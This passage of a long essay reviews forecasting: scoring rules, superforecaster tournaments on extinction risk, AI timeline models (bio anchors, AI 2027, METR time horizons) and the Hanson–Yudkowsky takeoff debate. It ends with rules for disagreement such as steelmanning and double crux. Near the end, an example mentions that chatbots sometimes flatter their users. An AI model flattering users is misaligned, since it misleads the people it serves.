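| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0101 | 4.61 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.21 |

Forecasts of 1% and 0.01% differ by a factor of 100, but if the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores differ by only 0.0001. The person who said 1% could offset that difference by forecasting 70.02% instead of 70% for an ordinary event that then happens. Under the logarithmic score, they would need to forecast about 70.7%, which is still a trivial change. Even if the original event does happen, the Brier scores differ by only 0.02. The logarithmic scores then differ by 4.6, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 100, but if the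 event is human extinction, nobody would be alive to calculate them.

If one forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 0.01% and another puts it at 1%, about 460 independent cases in a row without a disaster would favour the first by 100 to 1. An insurer can collect that many cases, but humanity can build its first superintelligence only once. An excellent record on questions where a reasonable probability lies between 5% and 95% is therefore weak evidence about whether a person's 0.01% should have been 1%.

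Scott Alexander made a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. AI specialists had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters had put it at about 0.4%. Alexander noted that survival to 2100 would be little evidence for either group. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.03, so someone who had trusted both groups equally would move from 50% to 50.7% confidence in the superforecasters.

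### The Good Judgment Project

The best evidence that people can learn to forecast comes from a contest that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had earlier spent two decades collecting political experts' predictions and found many of them hardly better than chance. He and Barbara Mellers entered the contest with a team of online volunteers, the Good Judgment Project. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), they won easily by identifying the most accurate 2% of their volunteers and putting these superforecasters in teams to test one another's reasoning.

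A forecaster could become a superforecaster by luck, but luck is unlikely to explain most cases, because the Good Judgment Project ranked people after seasons of about nine months and more than 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein 2023). Tetlock reported that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their place from one year to the next. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, a study of two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, also treats accuracy as a lasting trait and found that intelligence consistently predicted it. AI Impacts' review of the project's data, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, notes that intelligence mattered but did not dominate the other factors.

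Combining forecasts also helped. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives Brier scores of 0.146 for superforecasters' combined forecasts and 0.195 for regular forecasters' combined forecasts, so the superforecasters' error was about a quarter lower. The project's reported win over intelligence analysts is less certain. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed the evidence in 2022 and pointed out that the comparison was between the project's best statistical combination of forecasts and a prediction market among the analysts, so the different methods of combining forecasts may explain much of the gap.

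The result most relevant to the rationalist community comes from the project's random assignment of some volunteers to a training lesson lasting less than an hour. The lesson taught them to start from the record of similar cases, average different estimates, and watch for common biases. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the trained volunteers' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers in each of the four years.

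That gain is modest, for example from 0.20 to about 0.18, but remarkable for an hour's work. Because the volunteers were forecasting real events months after the lesson, this is much stronger evidence than CFAR's survey of its alumni. It supports the basic claim that studying probability and bias can improve judgment, at least among people who volunteer to forecast. The contest's questions also had precise wording and clear answers, usually within a year, which many important questions lack.

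### The community's own records

Members of the rationalist community also scored their own forecasts. PredictionBook, a website that Yudkowsky recommended to LessWrong's readers in 2009, let people record a prediction with a probability and later mark it right or wrong. From 2014 Alexander published yearly lists of predictions about politics, technology and his own life, and graded them in public at the end of each year, which few newspaper columnists do. In most years his results were reasonably close to his stated probabilities.

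Such records mainly show that their keepers can match numbers to feelings of confidence on questions they chose themselves. They are also short. Someone who makes 20 predictions at 90% confidence should get about 18 right, but a person whose predictions come true only 80% of the time would still get at least 18 right about one time in five. One event can also ruin many forecasts at once. The pandemic affected travel, share prices and public meetings together, so a list from January 2020 with separate predictions about each held much less independent information than the same number of unrelated predictions.

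Metaculus, a forecasting site that opened in 2015, provides a better test because many people answer the same questions under written rules. The site publishes its record, and its combined forecasts on yes-or-no questions have been well calibrated overall. But forecasters still disagree about catastrophes. Alexander found that in summer 2022 Metaculus users gave a 30% chance of a disaster killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. Superforecasters elsewhere had given 9% on a similarly worded question. Over the following year, the Metaculus estimate for such a disaster caused by AI rose from 6% to 15%. Alexander suspected that the site attracts people who already worry about existential risk.

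People in the community also often cite some members' early concern about COVID-19 as a success. In late February 2020 the blogger Jacob Falkovich published *Seeing the Smoke*, which compared the public's calm to the bystanders' behaviour in the smoke-filled room experiment and urged readers to prepare. Others on LessWrong had been discussing the virus for weeks, and a few said they had made money by betting that share prices would fall.

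This is an anecdote about one event. Nobody had counted how many of the community's earlier alarms were false, and people remember the warnings that came true. Some epidemiologists were also warning of a pandemic in January, and by the time Falkovich's essay appeared, American share prices had already been falling for several days.

Alexander drew a different lesson that April, in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*. He reported that on 20 February superforecasters had given only a 3% chance of more than 200,000 cases a month later, and cases did pass that number. He thought the people who had done well did so because they noticed that a 10% chance of a disaster was enough to justify buying supplies, not because they were especially good at predicting the pandemic. If he is right, the episode is better evidence for weighing probabilities against stakes than for the community's skill at estimating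 probabilities.

### A tournament about human extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, applied the methods of forecasting contests to the danger from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. It had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists. According to *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024), participants first forecast alone, then discussed their answers in groups of only superforecasters or only specialists. Next the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists. Finally everyone saw what the other groups had written. Participants could revise their forecasts after each stage, and they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

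The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they paid for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030, and gave prizes for well-argued explanations. For longer-range questions they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for correctly predicting what the other superforecasters and specialists will say. They call skill at this *intersubjective accuracy*. Hadshar's summary of the results on AI, written with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the tournament, gives these medians. A catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain.

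| Risk from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters in the top fifth for intersubjective accuracy | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| Extinction, AI specialists in the top fifth | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

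Different expectations about when AGI would arrive explain only part of the gap. When the organisers later asked people to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and disease. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to come from a general attitude to danger rather than from views about AI.

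The people best at predicting others' forecasts were less worried, which could be a reason to trust the lower figures. Some evidence links this skill, called intersubjective accuracy, to ordinary accuracy on short-range questions. But superforecasters were no better than specialists at predicting what specialists would say. They scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small social group whose members have discussed forecasts for years. The top fifth of AI specialists was five people. Someone who understood a danger that most participants missed would also predict their forecasts badly if they assumed that the others had understood it too.

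Months of discussion changed few minds, even though participants could earn money for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling among ideal Bayesians, but is less so among people who look for support for what they already believe and can't be proved wrong for decades. The discussion may also have been too shallow to persuade people. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, recalled that it was spread over 59 questions and that he met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many of the other superforecasters thought recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

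The specialists were also not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Participants discussing the announcement reported that 51% of specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The specialists who stayed may have been unusually willing to take strange dangers seriously.

Alexander, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, felt that the tournament had removed his usual excuses for disagreeing with experts. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, without claiming to have calculated the change. He might have lowered it further, but the sceptics' arguments seemed weak to him in McCluskey's account.

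### What happened next

Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. Four of these were about AI benchmarks, and on all four AI had progressed faster than participants expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
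|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are far from independent, since anyone who underestimated language models would probably miss all four. Multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were independent would favour the specialists' probabilities by about 65 to 1. Treating them as a single surprise, with a ratio between two and four, is more accurate. That still counts somewhat against the superforecasters on AI progress, but it doesn't show that the specialists were right about extinction, which also depends on whether people could keep control.

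Specialists did worse than superforecasters on carbon removal. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual failed to beat either a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, though it didn't beat the trend rule either.

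These early results did not show whom to believe about the rest of the century, although the organisers had hoped they would. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and the most accurate participants included both worried and unworried people.

### Expert panels and AI forecasters in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for their forecasts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 panellists expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had in summer 2025. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for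 superforecasters.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AGI by 2030 a 1% chance, while specialists gave it 9%. The two groups no longer seem far apart on timing, though the comparison is loose because the panel has different members and a different definition of AGI. Both groups may still expect progress to be slower than it is. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, FRI reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

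Even an elaborate survey can easily measure the wrong thing, as the panel has shown. Its survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each description as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) first reported the answers as probabilities. But a panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it slow, and would then answer 20% for "slow" while giving it a probability of zero. In November 2025 a reader objected on the EA Forum to how the survey framed these scenarios, and titotal later explained the error in full. FRI revised its report, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

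AI systems have begun to compete with human forecasters. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested language models on 464 questions from Metaculus. The best models' Brier scores appeared to beat the human crowd's but were clearly worse than those of a group of experts. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that on ForecastBench, FRI's test, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 by October 2025, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. Superforecasters were still ahead in March 2026.

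Critics disagree about whether ForecastBench favours humans or machines. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that the benchmark compares one model with the median of a crowd, which usually beats individuals. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues in effect that the test favours machines, because many of its questions suit data analysis and the superforecasters answered theirs only once, in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result.

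In the Metaculus Cup, the best-placed AI entries came 37th of 551 in summer 2025, 23rd of 539 that autumn and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. These ranks make the AI entries look better than they were, because most people answer only a few questions and can't collect many points. Among people who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, the same entries came 37th of 51, 23rd of 42 and 33rd of 54. The model in the spring contest was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken, so these results probably understate what AI can do now. AI can forecast thousands of questions under controlled conditions, which would be useful for studying forecasting methods, but a forecast of extinction can still be scored against only one future.

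### From next year to next century

Whether short-run forecasting skill carries over to long-run questions can matter a great deal in practice. Clancy asked whether speeding up science is worthwhile if it also helps people engineer deadly viruses. He calculated that the specialists' forecasts in the tournament implied an annual risk of extinction from such viruses about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did. On the specialists' figures, faster science could do more harm than good if the long-run future is worth more than a century of present welfare, whereas the future would have to be worth vastly more than that on the superforecasters' figures. He leans towards the superforecasters, though he had no long-range record to show which group was more accurate.

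Hardly anyone has such a record. According to *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, Luke Muehlhauser reviewed past attempts at long-range forecasting and found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. In 2023, Tetlock and three colleagues published one of the few direct tests, using forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Specialist knowledge can therefore improve forecasts decades ahead in some subjects but not in others, and it isn't obvious which group AI belongs to.

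Some of superforecasters' habits should still help. Someone who checks similar cases and keeps probabilities consistent won't rate extinction by 2030 as more likely than extinction by 2050, a mistake that one tournament participant recalled people making. But short-range questions also reward the assumption that little will change, which is usually right over a year and may be badly wrong about a new technology over fifty. The tournament's results fit this, since the no-change rule did well overall while superforecasters missed the jump in AI.

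The reverse inference, that accurate forecasters are worried about AI, has no better support. A commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that some of the strongest performers in Alexander's forecasting contests, including Metaculus and the group Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny, and such groups share members and ideas.

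Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting contests suit existential risk badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good early indicators are hard to find. The next large group of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The specialists put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. If Bostrom has done so, the result will favor the specialists by a likelihood ratio of nine, but if he hasn't, it will favor the superforecasters by a ratio of only about 1.09.

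## Forecasting AI from models and from base rates

A good score shows that someone forecasts well, but not how to forecast something new. Kahneman's best-known advice on this came from a failure of his own. In the 1970s he was helping to write a school textbook in Israel, and the whole team expected to finish in about two years. They had taken the inside view, using the chapters they already had to estimate how long the rest would take. Kahneman then asked a colleague for what he would later call the outside view, which is how similar teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken at least seven years. The book took eight years, and the colleague had predicted two despite knowing about the other teams.

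The inside view fails when the model leaves something out, and plans usually leave out delays that nobody can name in advance. The outside view relies on earlier cases, so it fails when they differ from the new one in a way that matters, and people can disagree about which cases to count.

Suppose someone in 2020 wants the probability of AGI by 2050 and has only the record of past failures. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this kind of case. If something hasn't happened in n years, the probability that it happens in the next m years is:

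m / (n + m + 1)

Counting from 1956, when AI research became a field, makes n 64 and gives a probability of 32%. Counting from 2012, when the neural networks behind today's AI had their breakthrough, gives 77%. Counting from 1770, when a fake chess-playing machine led Europeans to wonder whether machines could think, gives 11%. Nothing in the rule favours one starting date over another.

An inside view of the same question needs a model of what AGI requires and how soon people will meet those requirements. The model uses far more evidence, such as the falling price of computing, but one wrong assumption can shift the answer by decades.

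### The debate over a sudden takeoff

In late 2008, after two years of sharing a blog about bias, Hanson and Yudkowsky used these methods and reached opposite conclusions about what would happen once AI could improve itself. They argued the question in a series of posts, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate, quotes Yudkowsky's summary of his position, which predicted "a fast, local increase in capability". He expected one AI to become far smarter than anything else in the world within weeks or even hours. He reasoned from a mechanism, in which an AI that could rewrite its own design would use each improvement to find the next. Human inventors, by contrast, have improved their tools and knowledge but still invent with much the same brains as their ancestors. He called this a "weak inside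 view" because it let him predict the direction of change but not the dates.

Hanson started from the record of economic growth. By his estimates, humanity's output doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. The doubling time fell by a factor of about 280 with the shift to farming and about 60 with the shift to industry. Another fall in that range would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Even at that speed, Hanson expected the growth to spread across many firms and countries, so that no single project could overtake everyone else. He thought the first human-level AIs would probably be emulations, copies of human brains running on computers.

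Hanson and Yudkowsky each thought the other was misusing evidence. Hanson objected that nobody had tested ideas like recursive self-improvement on cases with a known outcome. Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works when the new case is of the same kind as the past ones, as when estimating how long another textbook will take to write. He argued that human brains had driven every episode in Hanson's record, so the record didn't cover a change in the brain itself. Both men knew Bayes' rule well, but it couldn't settle the dispute because they disagreed about which past cases resembled the new one.

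Later progress fits poorly with both. Hanson had expected AI to need many specialised modules, but one general training method now produces models that can program, translate and answer legal questions. He had also spoken well of Cyc, a project that spent decades entering common-sense facts by hand. Yudkowsky has claimed that the outcome on this point was even further from Hanson's position than his own position was. Machine learning has also advanced much faster than brain emulation, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that this makes Hanson's view of how AI would begin look less likely.

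On the other hand, AI has improved over years, in public, at several rival companies with enormous budgets, whereas Yudkowsky had expected it to come from a small group. The models also need vast amounts of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge over clever design. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concluded that Hanson had probably done "a little better". But the debate was mainly about what happens when AI improves itself with little human help, and AI companies have only begun to hand their research over to their models.

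### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate when a project could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She measured training in arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the leading language model that year, took about 10^23 of them.

Nobody knew how many operations it would take to train a transformative model, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists her six "anchors", with the median number of operations for each and the weight she gave it.

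| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The brain-like network, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
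| Long horizon | The brain-like network, with feedback after weeks to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

"Horizon" here means how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has improved it. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% probability to all six estimates being far too low.

She then estimated how quickly this much computing would become affordable. She expected its price to halve about every two and a half years from 2025, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest project to double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP.

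In a simplified version of the medium-horizon case, suppose a project in 2025 can afford the equivalent of 10^27 operations but needs 30 million times as many, which is about 25 doublings. If algorithms improve at the middle of Cotra's range, the trends in price, algorithms and spending add up to 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year. The project could then afford enough operations after 19 years, in 2044. Cotra's full calculation, which covered the whole range of requirements, gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

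### Yudkowsky's objection and the parameter that failed

Yudkowsky thought the biology was irrelevant. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue from 2021, he points out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, and that nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that people take the comparison of computation seriously only because they know less about it.

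In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power and predicted strong AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match it. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Yudkowsky thought that spreading probability over several such comparisons only repeated Moravec's mistake with each one.

He also expected estimates based on today's methods to tend to be too high, because researchers are always looking for methods that need less computing power, and thirty years is long enough to find entirely different ones. Cotra's calculation did allow for better algorithms. Yudkowsky answered that, at the rate of improvement she assumed, the techniques of 2006 should be able to reproduce the best AI of 2021 with about 50 times as much computing power, which he found absurd.

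The main error in Cotra's forecast did turn out to be her estimate of algorithmic progress. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that she came close on spending and prices, but that algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of the roughly 30% she had assumed. She had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, adjusted its figure towards slower progress, and told readers that she had studied this part least. With longer training runs included, effective computing power for training grew 10.7-fold a year. In the simplified calculation, correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress moves the date from 2044 to 2035, and using the full measured growth moves it to 2032. John Crox put the measured figures into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model and got 2030.

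By 2022, Cotra had moved her own median to about 2040, with a 15% probability by 2030. Her most important reason was that she had lowered her threshold to AI that could automate most AI research, since she thought it could quickly produce AI able to do the rest. Further down her list, she expected growing investment to speed up research on hardware and algorithms. Her last reason was a correction to her starting point, because a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much computing as she had assumed.

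The calculation had so many adjustable parts that it could also support quite different conclusions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, recalled changing each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he believed and getting a median of about 2030. Cotra's own median was about 2050, which suggests that much of the answer depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand.

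Alexander defends the anchors by noting that the extreme ones cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* compares this to an economist who forecasts modest growth by averaging in the return of Christ at one extreme and generous aliens at the other. Those scenarios might also cancel out, but a prime minister would still doubt the economist. The reply also argues that Yudkowsky had predicted the sort of change that came with models that reason at length before answering. Alexander thinks this change was too small to explain Cotra's error.

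The economist comparison is a fair criticism of the averaging, but Cotra's calculation was more useful than a bare opinion because she wrote down every assumption, so others could find the one that failed and replace it with a measurement. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late, but he gave others little to check. In his earlier review, *Biological Anchors*, Alexander could cite only the even odds on 2030 that Yudkowsky had offered half seriously.

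The corrected date of 2030 is not yet a success for the model either. Alexander judges the date by its agreement with what people in the field now expect, and nobody has built the system whose arrival the model is supposed to predict. It is still unknown whether the brain was a useful guide to how much computing that system needs.

### AI 2027 and the shape of a curve

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Alexander and two colleagues published in April 2025, starts from what AI systems can already do. In the scenario, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. One of the models behind these dates extrapolates *time horizons*, a measure METR had introduced a few weeks earlier. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

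P(success on a task that takes a person time t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Between 2019 and early 2025, the best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months.

To get a date from this, a forecaster has to choose a target horizon and decide how horizons will grow. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) considers the case where horizons double every 170 days. At the time, GPT-5 could do tasks of about 25 minutes with 80% reliability. A month of full-time work is nearly nine doublings longer, so AI would reach it in about four years.

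The forecast behind *AI 2027* gave a large share of the probability to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 170 days, the month-long tasks arrive after 2.8 years instead of four. At the four-year mark, the horizon is already about a century of full-time work. Soon afterwards it becomes infinite, because all the doublings together take only a limited time:

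170 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1,700 days

That date doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the start. A horizon that started at one second would also reach infinity after 1,700 days if its first doubling took as long.

This curve was a main target of titotal's (2025) *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal argued that the curve's assumed shape was largely responsible for the early dates and had little evidence to support it. titotal wants a model to have a strong theoretical justification, or a good fit to existing data, before anyone makes decisions based on it. *The practical value of flawed models* defends such forecasts in response, but even its writer reports finding superexponential growth suspicious enough to set its probability to about zero when trying out the code.

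The forecasters gave two theoretical reasons for the curve. First, an AI that can do any programming task a person can, however long, has an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. Second, they thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. These are reasons to expect growth to speed up at some point, but they don't show that the speed-up will begin now or that each doubling will take 10% less time than the last.

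Lifland accepted some of the corrections and revised the model, though titotal thought most of the objections still applied. Lifland also defended publishing it as the "least bad" model available, since others can criticise and improve a forecast only if they can see how it works. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data. Another participant answered that no model can be better than a bad one, citing the economist Paul Samuelson, who had predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one.

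The model shifted Lifland's own forecasts by a year or two, though a reader who knew only the title *AI 2027* could easily think the calculation had settled the date. In December 2024, his median date for AGI was 2032. By April 2025, two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for AI that outperforms human programmers. Lifland chose 2030 for that milestone, because the model might be mistaken or incomplete, and moved his date for AGI to 2031. After the corrections that summer, he moved it to 2033.

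### Checking the forecasts against events

In early 2026, the forecasters graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable quantities had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, the 23 months from publication to the superhuman programmer would become about 35, which would move its arrival to spring 2028. The forecasters were grading their own predictions, and 2025 was the easiest year to predict. The scenario's most dramatic claims concern what happens once AI greatly speeds up AI research, and 2025 provided little evidence about them.

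Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has since built a new model that forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Like Cotra's model, the new one estimates how much effective computing power such an AI requires, but it bases the estimate on METR's horizons, which measure AI systems, instead of on the brain. In its delayed second-quarter update for 2026, the organisation reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

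People who said in April 2025 that the scenario was too fast were right about that year, by the forecasters' own grading. But extending the old trend gave time horizons that were too short. In METR's figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. At one doubling every seven months, the best model a year later would have reached a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about twelve. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. titotal can't be scored in the same way, because criticising a model doesn't require giving a rival date.

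The faster growth fits the superexponential curve, but it would also fit a single change to a quicker, steady rate after companies began training models to reason at length. The two explanations differ most at long horizons, where METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours with its current tasks. Claude Mythos Preview had reached that limit by spring 2026.

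## Steelmanning and other rules for disagreement

Lifland and titotal studied the same model and data but disagreed about what to conclude. Members of the rationalist community thought many disputes last too long because people attack a weak version of the other side's view, so they adopted several rules to prevent this.

*Steelmanning* means answering an opposing argument in its strongest form, even if the opponent never put it that way. It is the opposite of attacking a "straw man", a weak version of a view that someone sets up to knock down. Suppose a critic says that AI can't be dangerous because it is only a computer program. A straw man of this argument would be that software never hurts anyone. A steelman might be that a program can act only through the equipment and permissions people give it, so people can limit the damage by limiting those.

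### Steelmanning and its relatives

| Rule | What to do | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Steelmanning | Improve the opposing argument, then answer it | You can't think of a stronger version |
| Principle of charity | Read unclear words in the way that makes the speaker most reasonable | The reading fits what the speaker said |
| Rapoport's rules | Restate the view, list what you agree with and what you learned, then criticise | The opponent wishes they had put it that way |
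| Ideological Turing test | Argue for the opposing view as its supporters would | Listeners can't tell you from a real supporter |

The principle of charity, which comes from the philosophy of language, is a rule for choosing among the things a speaker might have meant, while a steelman can go beyond anything the speaker meant. The philosopher Daniel Dennett drew up Rapoport's rules from the advice of the game theorist Anatol Rapoport.

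The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test (ITT) in 2011, after Paul Krugman claimed that liberals could explain conservative views better than conservatives could explain liberal ones. Caplan adapted Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass as human, by having an opponent of an idea try to pass as a supporter. According to *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, the reasoning is that an opponent who succeeds must understand the idea as a supporter does.

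The idea of steelmanning is older than the name. In 2008 the blogger Steven Kaas wrote that people who want the truth will fix their opponents' arguments for them. He thought you must beat both the argument in front of you and "the most horrible thing that can be constructed from its corpse". Alexander opened a LessWrong post with the passage in 2009, and by 2012 bloggers in the community were writing about the "steel man". But by 2017 some members were telling others to stop steelmanning, and cited Yudkowsky and Karnofsky in support.

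### Why disagreement looked like a failure

Part of the community's impatience with long disputes came from the mathematician Robert Aumann's 1976 proof that two ideal Bayesians with the same prior can't agree to disagree. If each knows the other's credence in a claim, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, the two credences must be equal, even if their evidence differs.

Suppose someone draws a card numbered from 1 to 9, and the claim is that it is a 3 or a 4. Priya learns only which range the number is in: 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Tom learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is 9. The card is a 1. Priya knows it is 1, 2 or 3, so her credence in the claim is 1/3. Tom knows it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so his is 1/2.

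They tell each other these numbers, but not what they saw. From Tom's 1/2, Priya can work out that the card is no higher than 4, which she already knew, so she says 1/3 again. If the card were a 4, Priya would have known it was 4, 5 or 6, and she could have worked out which from Tom's answer. Since she still says 1/3, Tom can tell that the card must be 1, 2 or 3, and his credence falls to 1/3 as well.

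In a 2004 paper, Hanson and the economist Tyler Cowen argued that people who honestly sought the truth would treat one another's opinions as evidence, and concluded that most lasting disagreements involve some self-deception. Hanson brought the idea to Overcoming Bias, where it made a persistent dispute look like a sign that somebody was reasoning badly.

People in real disagreements don't meet the theorem's conditions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* singles out the assumption of identical priors as a problem, and adds that people can find it hard to make their honest estimates common knowledge. Tom's inference also depended on his certainty that Priya would have spotted the 4. In an argument about AI, each person suspects that the other has made a mistake somewhere, so the other's disagreement is much weaker evidence.

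People can also agree without having pooled what they know. If two coins are tossed and Priya sees only one while Tom sees only the other, both will give a credence of 1/2 to the claim that the coins match. They could exchange that number forever without learning whether the claim is true, but they would find out if they told each other what they saw.

### Double crux

CFAR taught a procedure that gets people to exchange reasons instead of numbers. A *crux* is a claim that someone's opinion depends on, so that if they changed their mind about the claim, they would change the opinion too. A *double crux* is a claim that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. Duncan Sabien (2017), in *Double crux*, explained the method to LessWrong's readers. CFAR's own copy of the explanation compares it to a folk recipe, because several instructors were still trying out variations.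 Here is how it might work for two people who disagree about the goals of AI systems:

1. **Find a real disagreement.** Nadia thinks trained systems will develop goals their makers didn't intend, and Owen thinks they won't. Owen accepts that chatbots sometimes flatter their users, so they aren't arguing about small faults.
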